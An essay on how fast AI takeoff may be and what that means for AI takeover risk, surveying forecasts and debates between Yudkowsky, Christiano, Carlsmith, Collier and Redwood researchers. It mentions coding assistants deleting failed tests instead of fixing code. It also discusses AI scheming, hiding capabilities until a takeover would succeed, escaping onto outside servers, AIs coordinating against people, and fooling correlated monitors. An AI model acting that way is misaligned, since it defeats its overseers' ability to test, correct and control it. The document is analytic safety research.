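Laboratory experiments take time that no amount of thinking can eliminate. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) models this with an agent that tests ideas one at a time. With probability β the agent picks a good idea, and otherwise it picks at random from a pool in which a fraction r are good, so its chance of success per test is β + (1 − β)r. If a tenth of the ideas are good, an agent that always picks a good one (β = 1) progresses 5.3 times as fast as an agent with β = 0.1. It is never more than ten times as fast, however rare good ideas are.

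Intelligence doesn't shorten the tests themselves in this model. When Luuk simulated a physical setting in which each test took 100 times as long as in a digital one, the perfect chooser needed 902 units of time to finish, compared with 9.4 in the digital one. Requiring permission for some actions also reduced the benefit of intelligence. In the digital setting, an agent with a β of 0.9 was 8.6 times as fast as one with 0.1, but only 2.8 times as fast once some steps needed authorisation.

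The formula shows that even excellent choices of experiments may not be enough to turn decades of research into days. It is weaker as a limit on intelligence in general, because Luuk's agents can't invent quicker tests, run many at once or replace an experiment with a simulation. The cap also depends on which agents are compared. An agent with a β of 0.9 could be up to 1,000 times as fast as one with a β of 0.0009.

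AI research is mostly digital, and Luuk accepts that the limit is weaker in digital fields. Physical experiments therefore probably add little time to takeoff, if takeoff is defined as ending when AI reaches some level of ability. They matter more for the hazard that follows. If an AI needed new biotechnology or nanotechnology to seize control, it might have to spend months or years on laboratory work, which it could avoid if breaking into existing computer systems were enough.

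Adoption takes longer still, but nobody knows how much longer. Sarma and colleagues report that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for the full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier, while the date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Estimates that shift this much in one year are weak evidence of how long the lag between the two will be.

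### Earlier estimates

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky was the best-known early advocate of a very short takeoff. In the 2008 version that Luuk quotes, an AI passes a critical point and then improves itself to superintelligence in "weeks or less". Yudkowsky expected this to happen inside a single project while the rest of the world carried on much as before. On this view, nearly all of the cumulative hazard of AI takeover falls in the weeks after the critical point.

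Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argued in the 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds* that takeoff would be slow, which he defined by economic growth. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles within some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19 percent a year, several times the usual rate. In a slow takeoff, people would live alongside powerful AI for years before the most extreme changes, and the danger would begin earlier and last longer than Yudkowsky expected. However, the definition covers only output, so it doesn't rule out a sudden jump in AI's abilities. AI could become superintelligent in a month, and the economy could still take four years to double while people and machines built the factories.

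Davidson estimated in 2023 that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of cognitive tasks to all of them. According to the AI Futures Project, the model split AI research and development into many tasks and forecast how much more computing power and how much better software full automation would require. A three-year takeoff would give governments some time to react, but if the hazard rises steeply with capability, most of the risk would still fall towards the end.

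### The AI Futures Project's forecasts

In December 2025, Eli Lifland, one of the project's forecasters, gave odds for how long takeoff would last. With Lifland's settings, the model's probability of superintelligence arriving was 26 percent within a year of Automated Coder and 43 percent within three years. Lifland raised these to 30 and 60 percent, mainly because the model leaves out AI's effects on chip production and the wider economy. That left a 40 percent chance of a takeoff longer than three years.

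The project's proposal for regulation uses an illustrative figure of 18 months, which is close to a simple estimate based on *AI 2027*. In that scenario, AI goes from full coding automation to superintelligence in about a year. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had run at roughly 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that pace, takeoff would last about 18 months, from late 2027 to mid-2029. Preliminary data in July raised the estimated pace to 75 percent, which would shorten takeoff to 16 months. The match isn't exact because the proposal's 18 months ends at Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is less capable than superintelligence.

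Most of the project's later updates concern when takeoff starts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for Automated Coder had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A much bigger change followed in November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they now expected AI that can replace all human AI researchers in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI will arrive before 2028.

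Those forecasts imply a short takeoff as well as an early one. If AI has not yet made human AI researchers obsolete, and Top-Expert-Dominating AI arrives before 2028, the two milestones must be less than 14 months apart. So each forecaster gives at least a 35 percent chance to a gap that short.

The project's record gives reason for caution about these numbers. Less than three months before the November update, even its most aggressive forecast put the chance of the speed-up the project now infers from Anthropic's data below 4 percent. The model is also sensitive to inputs that nobody can measure well. METR found that changing one assumption, about whether it gets progressively easier to extend the length of tasks AI can do, could move the forecast arrival of Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049.

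### The speed-up at Anthropic

The November revision came mostly from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. It tracked an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives the range as 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times with other companies' models included. METR tentatively attributes 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI and sees no obvious bottleneck in the coming year.

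Doubling the overall pace of progress takes far more than twice the research labour. Part of normal progress comes from larger training runs, so Cotra estimates that algorithms would have to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast, or 2 to 3 times as fast after allowing for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up. Under the square-root rule, that takes 4 to 9 times as much labour, and diminishing returns raise this further, perhaps to 10 times. Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI makes them about 12 times as productive, which is surprisingly close to that figure, although people may misjudge their own productivity.

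Several people accept the acceleration but doubt that AI caused most of it. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power that researchers use for experiments, which a company would have good reason to expand as its researchers became more productive. Tadepalli models software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45, so tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast. After accounting for experiment compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. This matters for takeoff because a company can't keep tripling its chips as easily as its AI labour.

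Another explanation is that Anthropic had a one-off speed-up that OpenAI had a year earlier. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), notes that OpenAI's progress also roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced models that reason at length before answering. Coding agents were too weak then to have caused that. Such a change might look like the one in figures from the research group Epoch AI, where the best reasoning models have gained a steady 14 index points a year, compared with 6 for other models. A one-off increase in the rate of progress would bring takeoff closer without making it accelerate.

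METR's account is partly compatible with this, since it gives other causes a larger role in late 2025 and makes AI the main cause only more recently. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including its reasons for crediting AI. The doubling therefore seems better established than its cause. Even a perfect measurement would cover only progress before takeoff or, at most, its beginning. We still wouldn't know how many more index points separate today's AI from AI far beyond human ability, or whether the pace will hold until then.

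### Other measures of progress

OpenAI's data show an even sharper change in trend. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, compared 13 of the company's models by their loss, which measures how badly each one predicts unseen text from OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

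The jump doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Kaplan (2026) explains in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that teaches it to do things like write code and solve science problems. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, says that researchers can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, the first stage. But there is no agreed way to convert a fall in loss into progress between takeoff milestones. The timing may also have an ordinary explanation. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled for two years to scale up pretraining, then fixed the problem, applied two years of accumulated research at once and drew on surplus computing power. If so, part of the fall is catching up, and the steep slope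 should not last.

In tests of finished models, Epoch AI found strong evidence on three of four measures that progress since 2023 has sped up instead of following one straight line. The three were the capabilities index, METR's estimates of the length of tasks AI can complete, and an index built from mathematics benchmarks. Two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted these measures best, and the line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. This pattern fits a single change of method better than a loop in which each round is faster than the last, although the early rounds of such a loop would be hard to tell from a straight line.

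### The range of durations

The shortest current estimates assume that the speed-up compounds. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year of November 2026. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Christiano, long associated with slow takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon and thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months. Both estimates count from the present and include any wait before takeoff begins, so takeoff itself would have to be shorter.

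Others have changed their views less. Davidson treats the METR assessment as strong evidence that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress will then accelerate until it produces superintelligence. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. If AI research is fully automated in 2027, as the AI Futures Project expects, Patel's forecast implies a takeoff of up to about three years.

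Durations of well over three years are still defensible, though Lifland gave them a 40 percent chance before the 2026 evidence was available. They would probably require the loop to stall until companies could build many more chips. METR did not find a bottleneck in the year ahead, which is some evidence against such a stall, but weak evidence about what will limit research once AI labour is a hundred times as plentiful. A takeoff of decades would require an even longer-lasting obstacle, or an endpoint that depends on how fast the economy adopts AI.

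## Why a fast takeoff may allow only one attempt

If takeoff lasts only months, as several recent forecasts imply, people will have little time to correct their mistakes. Eliezer Yudkowsky makes the stronger claim that if the first AI able to take over the world is unsafe, it will do so, and its developers won't get to build a better version. He calls the use of that AI the "first critical try", where a critical try is one whose failure would be irreversible, so that nobody could learn from it. Most of this argument seems to hold even if takeoff is slow, although some critics think it requires a fast one. Takeoff speed would still strongly affect how well prepared people are.

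### The argument in four premises

Yudkowsky gave the best-known early statement of the argument in the 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. Applied to a fast takeoff, it has four premises:

1. AI goes from being unable to take over the world to being able to.
2. It crosses this line faster than people can notice and respond.
3. Safety methods that people have tested on AI below the line may fail on AI above it.
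4. A failure above the line is irreversible.

Bostrom calls the ability to take over the world a decisive strategic advantage, which he defines as a level of advantage sufficient "to achieve complete world domination" (quoted in Sotala, 2016, *Decisive Strategic Advantage without a Hard Takeoff (part 1)*). Yudkowsky gives several examples of abilities that would be enough. An AI might design microscopic machines and pay someone over the internet to assemble the first ones, or it might break into enough computers to build a successor smarter than itself. Only one such route has to work, so doubts about microscopic machines weaken the first premise less than one might expect.

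Yudkowsky cites AlphaZero as evidence of how quickly AI can pass human ability. The program overtook all human knowledge of the board game Go after about a day of playing against itself. This shows that AI needn't slow down when it reaches human level, but Go is an easy case because a program can practise it by playing an enormous number of games in a day. It can't practise taking over the world. Still, governments might fail to keep up even if the transition were much slower. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues more generally that changes would come much faster than society's institutions are built to handle, leaving no time for slow trial and error.

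The speed at which a takeoff becomes too fast depends on how much capability separates an AI whose takeover attempt would fail from one whose attempt would succeed. Suppose, for illustration, that the gap is a twentieth of the capability index in Gan's model. In a five-year takeoff at constant speed, AI would cross it in three months. In Gan's accelerating scenario, AI covers the upper half of the index in the last three months, so it would cross a gap of the same size there in about nine days. A company might notice suspicious behaviour, investigate it and retrain the model in three months, but probably not in nine days.

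The third premise starts from how developers train AI, which is to let it act and penalise the behaviour they don't want. They can't do this with a successful takeover, so they have to train weaker AI, or train in situations where takeover is impossible, and hope that the good behaviour carries over. A capable AI may also be able to tell whether an opportunity to take over is real. One participant in a later debate compared this to a satellite with separate software for testing and for launch, whose engineers may test only the testing software. An AI that wanted power would have good reason to pass every test and misbehave only once it could win.

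Yudkowsky has illustrated the problem with made-up numbers. In his example, two dozen things change between AI whose failures people can survive and AI whose failures they can't. Developers see early signs of twelve of these changes and deliberately provoke another six in the laboratory. Nobody foresees the remaining six, which cause a third of the safety methods to fail, and everyone dies.

As one reader objected, the last step follows only if every method has to work. If five methods each have a two-thirds chance of working and their failures are independent, the chance that all five work is 13 percent, but the chance that at least one works is over 99 percent. With monitoring, a single working monitor might be enough to catch the AI. But the monitors' failures probably wouldn't be independent, since an AI trying to deceive one monitor will try to deceive the others too.

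Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from the fourth premise, because with unlimited retries people would work out how to build safe superintelligence within a hundred years. He guesses that a textbook from a century in the future would let people solve the problem in six months, so it may not be very complicated. Without that textbook, they will rely on untried methods the first time it matters.

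Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Collier's critical review, *More Was Possible*, quotes the book's version of the claim: "Humanity only gets one shot at the real test." Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. MIRI was already very pessimistic before the book came out. In *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, Kraus (2025) recalls that a MIRI co-founder announced a "death with dignity" strategy on April Fools' Day in 2022, ostensibly as a joke.

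In the central story of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, a company leaves a new AI called Sable to think for sixteen hours overnight. Sable arrives at ways of thinking that its safeguards don't detect, escapes, and takes over the world. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that real safeguards have already failed in a similar way. Companies trained early chatbots in English to refuse requests for methamphetamine recipes, and in 2024 users could still get round the refusals by asking in Portuguese. This is decent evidence that safety training can miss cases its designers didn't anticipate. It's weaker evidence that failure is likely on the critical try, because nobody treated the recipes as a threat to humanity.

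### When a try becomes critical

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has tried to define what a critical try involves. In a loose sense, critical tries are very common. The first sip from a new bottle of water is one, because a drinker killed by poison could not learn from the mistake. Nobody worries about this, because the water is almost certainly safe. So even if AI development includes a critical try, we still need a reason to think failure is likely.

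People sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. Carlsmith says they usually do this by practising in safer conditions that resemble the real ones closely enough. The worry about AI is that no such practice will be good enough. This needs its own evidence, separate from any evidence that a catastrophe would be irreversible. Carlsmith also stresses that people can learn from failures that don't kill everyone. If a company catches an AI attempting a takeover, it can study what went wrong before building anything stronger.

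Carlsmith places the first critical try at the point where AI first gains a decisive strategic advantage. Until then, AI couldn't take over even if it tried, but from that point on people are safe only if it chooses not to. People may not know when they have reached that point, and surviving it wouldn't end the risk, since they might later build a more powerful AI that could also take over.

"AI" here could mean one system or thousands. Carlsmith distinguishes four types of decisive advantage:

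| Type | What would be enough for a takeover | Prospects for avoiding it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unilateral | One AI tries, without help from other AIs | Achievable if the rest of the world stays strong enough relative to each AI |
| Coordination | A group of AIs tries together, and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to restrain others |
| Short-term correlation | Several AIs grab power within a short period, without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off communication between them doesn't prevent it |
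| Long-term correlation | Several AIs grab power over a long period, without coordinating | Easier than the short-term type, because people have time to reverse each attempt |

Defending against one powerful AI can help create a coordination advantage. If only a superintelligent security system can stop a superintelligent hacker, people will put such systems in charge of their networks. The hacker and the security system might then be able to take over together, though neither could alone. Carlsmith thinks preventing AIs from coordinating could be an important defence while they are only somewhat smarter than people. Preventing coordination looks much harder once AIs interact in ways nobody understands.

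The types of correlation depend directly on time. Suppose one AI escapes from its company and copies itself onto servers in one country, and another later does the same elsewhere without having contacted the first. If the escapes are six months apart, governments may have dealt with the first before the second begins, but if they are only days apart, governments have to handle both at once. Attempts could also come close together because a war gives many AIs the same opportunity, or because one AI's attempt prompts others to join in. A fast takeoff makes this worse because more of these dangers arise in the time people need to recover from one.

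A fast takeoff also makes a unilateral advantage more likely, because one AI could improve before the world's defences do. But none of the four types requires a particular takeoff speed. Carlsmith thinks that if AI development continues unabated, some group of AIs will probably gain a coordination advantage eventually.

### Learning beforehand

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to *AGI Ruin*, Paul Christiano accepts that people have to succeed on the first critical try. But he says Yudkowsky often equivocates between this and a much stronger claim, that nobody can learn anything from earlier experiments and failures about alignment, which means getting an AI's goals to be compatible with human survival and control.

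Being unable to learn from one particular failure doesn't imply that people will know nothing when they face it. This is easy to overlook, but accusing *AGI Ruin* of doing so isn't entirely fair, because Yudkowsky says there that people can gather all sorts of information from weaker systems. Christiano expects researchers to learn a lot by building small-scale models of alignment failures and by trying to meet standards for understanding AI that current methods don't meet.

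Christiano also doubts that safety methods will have to handle a sudden leap in intelligence. Developers can keep training an AI as it gradually becomes more intelligent, so they needn't train a weak one and hope it still behaves well after a huge increase. And by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it should also be able to speed up alignment research greatly, so a fast takeoff would be less likely to leave developers poorly prepared.

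But companies that can learn won't necessarily do so. Christiano observes that people usually solve technical problems because failures force them to, whereas a company can probably sell valuable AI without having solved alignment. He concludes that this makes the institutional problem vastly harder but affects the scientific one much less. He also thinks there's a good chance that an AI catastrophe would look like an abrupt coup, and a real chance that AI would go from having a large impact to transforming the world beyond recognition within months. His more recent view, that AI could take over within six to twelve months, leaves much less time for the experiments that this reply relies on.

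### Whether gradual progress gives more than one shot

Collier argues that the one-shot claim depends on a hidden assumption that today's AI is so unlike future superintelligence that studying it teaches us nothing. Collier thinks people will have more than one shot at aligning superintelligence if progress is continuous, even if it is relatively fast. This is a bold claim, since continuous progress can still be very quick. Yudkowsky told Collier that the argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff.

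Max Harms (2025), who works at MIRI, defends Yudkowsky's position in *Contra Collier on IABIED*. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers detect so late that there is time for only one mission to deflect it. Engineers would have decades of relevant experience with spacecraft, but they would still have only one shot, because failure would be lethal, global and irreversible. Harms also notes that Sable, the AI in Yudkowsky and Soares's story, doesn't go through anything like an intelligence explosion until after it has taken over. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote the story that way to show that their argument didn't need one.

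Harms agrees that a long period with weaker AI would help, because people would learn from failures along the way. But overcoming a weak AI that tries to take over doesn't give people experience with one strong enough to succeed. In Harms's view, people would be learning from failures at related and probably easier goals, and would still have only one attempt at the real goal.

One could object that the word "first" is misleading, because developers will have built and tested many weaker AIs before anyone builds one able to take over the world. The first attempt to align an AI with that ability might be the hundredth attempt to align a powerful AI. The earlier attempts are reassuring only if those AIs resemble the dangerous one in the ways that matter.

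Yudkowsky makes a similar point with a story about a city that raises a dragon. Its keepers may have years of experience with the young animal, but one day it will be strong enough to burn the city down. From then on, their safety depends on whether what they learned from the young dragon applies to the adult. This is true whether the dragon matures in a day or a decade, although keepers who had a decade would presumably know more.

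In a response to Harms, Collier withdraws the suggestion that the book's argument needs an intelligence explosion, but maintains that it needs some radical discontinuity between the dangerous AI and earlier systems. Collier also denies that every misaligned superintelligence could take over the world, because its success would depend on who opposes it as well as on how intelligent it is. AI might surpass human experts across a wide range of abilities and still be unable to defeat everyone, especially if it needed new biological weapons that took many slow laboratory experiments to develop. At that level of ability, the outcome would depend on how people and other AIs respond.

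This is a good reason not to treat the line as a fixed level of intelligence. If defences improve alongside AI, people might postpone the first critical try for years, or prevent some types of decisive advantage altogether. But this isn't quite an argument that they would get more than one attempt, because if AI eventually becomes able to defeat all opposition, people will still have to get that AI right the first time. Collier concludes only that gradual progress means we might be fine, and Harms accepts that the book doesn't prove that superintelligence would certainly kill everyone. They seem to disagree less about whether there is a final test than about how much the earlier tests resemble it.

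AI behaviour could also change suddenly even if capability rises smoothly. In a published discussion (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021), Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95 percent of what it is doing from its operators. It does nothing suspicious, because they would catch it. Perhaps two hours later, a slightly better AI can hide everything, and it strikes. Yudkowsky compares this to the first nuclear reactor. An hour before it became critical, the uranium pile was almost critical but produced hardly any power.

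How much warning people get therefore depends on how long an AI is willing to wait. An AI that acts on a 1 percent chance of success will fail 99 times out of 100, and people may then discover the danger in time. One that waits for a 95 percent chance will fail only one time in twenty. When progress is slow, an AI still has an incentive to wait, but it has to stay hidden for longer, possibly through several rounds of retraining. Christiano adds that training works against hiding, because developers reward AI for impressive work, which tends to eliminate systems that conceal what they can do. If so, people should at least see AI with slightly less impressive abilities before a dangerous one arrives, though they might not find out what its goals are.

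### A window of three years

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, raised a related objection in an online exchange with people from MIRI. They thought that a MIRI summary of the case against superintelligence effectively relied on a very fast takeoff. If AI roughly as good as human professionals were around for three years before AI became vastly superhuman, the danger would be much more obvious, especially to people inside the AI companies. Researchers could study when AI turns against its developers and test ways to prevent it. They could also use the human-level AI for alignment research, controlling it with methods that might fail against a smarter system.

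The Redwood side estimated that a three-year window would make AI takeover look about a third as likely. That is a large change, but it might not affect what people should do. Someone who started at 90 percent would still be at 30 percent, which is high enough to justify drastic precautions. Harms responded roughly this way, asking whether the window would change the overall message. Another participant from MIRI's side doubted that anyone could predict what the window would look like well enough to rely on it. These are reasonable replies to the charge of giving bad advice, but they don't really address the complaint that the summary left out a step, because the chance of survival could differ greatly with and without the window.

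Greenblatt's hopes rest partly on when AI starts scheming, meaning that it pretends to cooperate while secretly working against its developers. Greenblatt gives about a 60 percent chance that AI won't do this in most situations until some time after it surpasses top human experts at nearly everything, and perhaps a 35 percent chance that this holds and people also successfully hand alignment research over to AI. Greenblatt had in mind at least six months to a year in which AI is very helpful for safety research, so this outcome doesn't require a full three years.

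Scheming is most dangerous if it starts at about the capability level at which AI could take over the world. Shlegeris argues that there is no strong reason for the two to coincide. If scheming starts much earlier, researchers can study it in AI that is too weak to take over. If it starts much later, they can get help from AI that is more capable than they are and isn't working against them.

A faster takeoff leaves researchers less time between when AIs start scheming and when they are able to take over. That time equals the capability gap between the two points divided by the speed of progress. Suppose the gap is a fifth of the capability index and progress is constant. A three-year takeoff would give researchers about seven months, while a three-month takeoff would give them about 18 days, which is hardly enough to design and run a serious experiment.

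Yudkowsky doubts that even a gradual takeoff would let people learn by experiment. He argues that many other developments would also have to be conveniently spaced out before AI could take over, including AI surpassing individual people, surpassing humanity as a whole, and improving itself. Companies would also have to stop when their methods failed. Yudkowsky points out that AI coding assistants were already deleting failed tests instead of fixing their programs, and that no worldwide halt followed. Shlegeris replies that the argument was about whether a gradual takeoff would allow people to learn by experiment, not about what companies will actually do. Both could be right, in which case three years would be enough time for a careful society but not for ours.

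### Decisive advantage in a gradual takeoff

*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that a single project could get far enough ahead to overpower everyone else even in a gradual takeoff. "Soft takeoff" here means a transition like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. For much of history, a 30-year lead in technology was probably not enough to conquer the world, but since the Industrial Revolution it plausibly has been. If progress became 10 to 100 times faster again, a lead of four months to three years would be worth as much as those 30 years. Leads of that length are already fairly common. So a company that started takeoff a year ahead, and stayed a year ahead, could gain a decisive advantage even if its technology never made a sudden jump.

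Kokotajlo later concluded that this argument has a serious flaw, which he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. A lead measured in time shrinks when everyone speeds up. Suppose a company has 30 secret ideas and its rivals discover ten a year, so the company is three years ahead. If the rivals start discovering 100 a year, the same 30 ideas put the company less than four months ahead. Those ideas are still worth only three years of progress at the old pace, and the company would need 300 for its lead to be worth 30 years.

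The company could stay three years ahead throughout the takeoff if it made nearly all its progress using its own secrets, because its extra ideas would help it discover still more. But if 90 percent of its new ideas came from public research, its rivals would speed up almost as much as it did. Kokotajlo concludes that if the leader produces only a small share of overall progress, keeping a three-year lead through a soft takeoff is almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a 30-year one would have been in the twentieth century.

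The correction makes a decisive advantage less likely in a gradual takeoff, but doesn't rule it out. Kokotajlo thinks that doing 30 percent of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably be enough for one company to gain such an advantage. Theft and leaks could also spread discoveries more slowly than the company makes them. Spies had decades to copy the inventions of the Industrial Revolution from a whole economy, but in a takeoff they might have only a few years or months to steal from a single well-guarded company. The company also wouldn't have to win a war. Kokotajlo imagines the AI it built taking control of it, and the company then gaining control of its own government through lobbying and political campaigns.

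Christiano agreed that a major country could pull ahead in this way and win a war easily, and that the time needed would shrink as progress accelerated. Kokotajlo came to think that many powerful AIs turning on people together was more plausible than one project defeating everybody else. In Carlsmith's terms, those AIs would have a coordination advantage. This wouldn't require any company to be far ahead of its rivals, so shrinking leads don't protect against it.

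### Which premises depend on speed

Only the second premise is about speed, and people could face a critical try even if it were false. Yudkowsky treats the deadline and the single attempt as separate difficulties. In his view, solving alignment would be extremely hard by historical standards if people had limited time but unlimited safe retries, and also if they had unlimited time but had to succeed on the first critical try. A slow takeoff gives people more time but doesn't let them repeat the attempt.

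The first premise depends partly on speed. A decisive advantage could arise at any speed, but a slower takeoff gives other people and AIs more chance to keep up, which makes it less likely that one AI could take over alone. Irreversibility doesn't depend on speed because, by definition, people can't stop an AI that has a decisive advantage, even if its takeover takes months.

The third premise depends mainly on how much changes between the last AI that people can safely test and the first that could take over. Takeoff speed affects this indirectly. If a company finishes a new model every three months, a three-year takeoff includes about a dozen models, each a modest step beyond the last. A three-month takeoff might include only one, so the company would have to go from near-human to far-superhuman AI without testing anything in between. The difference would be smaller if AI also made each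 model faster to build and test. Even a small step can be dangerous if it lets an AI hide completely.

The critical try is therefore mostly a step hazard, so slowing down reduces the danger only through what people learn in the meantime. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, concludes that the slower a takeoff people expect, the less they should focus on getting every technical detail right in advance, and the more they should build the capacity to steer governments and companies. If the four premises are right, though, a slow takeoff would still call for a good deal of technical preparation, and people might have to pass the same kind of test again with each more powerful AI.

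## How a slow takeoff spreads danger over many occasions

A company that finishes a new model every three months would build twenty of them during a five-year takeoff. Suppose each one has a 10 percent chance of causing an irreversible catastrophe. The chance of avoiding catastrophe with all twenty would be about 12 percent if the risks are independent, and 90 percent if they are perfectly correlated.

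### Twenty trials at 10 percent

If each of twenty models carries an independent 10 percent risk of catastrophe, the probability of surviving all twenty is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the total risk is about 88 percent. Surviving the first nineteen would not change the 10 percent risk from the twentieth.

The total is much lower if all twenty risks depend on one unknown fact. For example, every model might come from the same training method, with a 10 percent chance that the method produces AI that turns on people. If it does, the first model is fatal, and otherwise all twenty are harmless, so the total risk is 10 percent, the same as for a single model.

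Risk can also fall with experience. If it starts at 10 percent and halves with each new model, the total levels off near 19 percent, however many models follow. But the total stays low only if risk falls steeply. If, from the same start, each model is only a tenth less risky than the one before, the total reaches 60 percent after twenty models.

| How the twenty risks are related | Total risk |
| --- | --- |
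| Independent, 10 percent each | 88% |
| Half of the 10 percent comes from one shared flaw, half is independent | 68% |
| Each model is a tenth less risky than the last | 60% |
| Four training methods in turn, each with its own shared unknown | 34% |
| Each model is half as risky as the last | 19% |
| One unknown shared by all twenty | 10% |

The 88 percent figure also depends on the assumption that a small improvement is as risky as a large one. If the danger were all step hazard, splitting one leap with a 10 percent risk into twenty steps would leave the total at 10 percent. But every model probably carries some risk, however small the improvement, because each training run can go wrong in a new way and each release is another chance for the company to make a security mistake.

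### Whether successive models share their flaws

Developers train successive models on similar text with similar methods, and they reuse safety techniques that seemed to work before. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, calls early choices of this kind "foundational imprints" because their effects may carry over into later systems. These similarities make the risk depend more on a single shared unknown. New training methods, new uses and ordinary human mistakes have the opposite effect, because they create risks that earlier models didn't have. Safety research makes the falling pattern more likely, although growing capability could cancel its effect or even make the risk rise.

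There is decent evidence that today's models share weaknesses. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer, using more than 350 models. On one set of exam questions, when both models were wrong, they agreed 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for random guessing among the wrong answers. On another set the figures were 42 and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

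Kim and colleagues also simulated twenty firms that each interview the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If the firms ranked people independently and at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. An applicant rejected by one model was probably rejected by many of the others too, so applying to more firms helped much less than it would have with independent rankings.

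*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by three companies' models on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. A standard statistical model of correlated yes-or-no events (the beta-binomial) gives a rough idea of how much higher correlation could lower the total risk. With twenty risks of 10 percent each, the chance that at least one occurs is 54 percent at a correlation of 0.2 and 18 percent at 0.77.

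Those totals are only illustrations. Wrong answers in exams and forecasts are a poor proxy for catastrophes, and none of these studies tested whether a dangerous flaw persists from one generation of models to the next. Still, the studies make full independence hard to believe.

Correlation lowers the total risk from a series of models, but it also weakens any defence that relies on several AI monitors. Three monitors that each miss 10 percent of takeover attempts would together miss one in a thousand if they failed independently, but one in ten if they had the same blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike* raises this worry about AI oversight in general, since people will rely on that oversight most when they find it hardest to spot models' mistakes themselves.

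The first model also might not reveal a flaw that all the models share. If flawed AI waits until it is strong enough to win, the total risk is still 10 percent, but getting through most of the series without a catastrophe is little reassurance.

### Christiano's whimper and bang

So far, each model has been treated as either fatal or harmless. But people could survive every individual failure and still end up in a position they can't recover from. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* describes two ways this could happen.

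The first, which Christiano calls "going out with a whimper", arises because trial and error works best on goals people can measure quickly. It is easier to reduce the number of reported crimes than to prevent crime, and easier to persuade a voter than to help that voter work out what is true. AI would make this difference much larger because it can try a vast number of strategies. Companies would increase their profits by manipulating customers and regulators. Police forces would improve their figures by suppressing complaints and hiding failures. For a while, people would notice these problems and choose better measures. As the systems became more complicated, people would need AI to do this too, and they would judge its work by something else they could measure.

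Eventually, many automated systems would resist any large attempt at reform, because reform would interfere with their targets. The process would then be irreversible, but it would be very hard to say when that point had been reached. People would be getting richer, and experts could reasonably disagree about whether anything was wrong. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when most people agree that society has gone off course. Countries that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

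In the second story, "going out with a bang", training produces some AI systems that want influence. They behave well because being useful is the best way to get it. Now and then one of them fails badly, for example when an automated company takes its customers' money and disappears. People deal with these failures, but they come to depend on AI so heavily that they couldn't recover if a large share of it failed at once. The influence-seeking systems then have less reason to behave. A war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack sets off a few failures, which set off others. Afterwards, people face many sophisticated systems that they can't remove.

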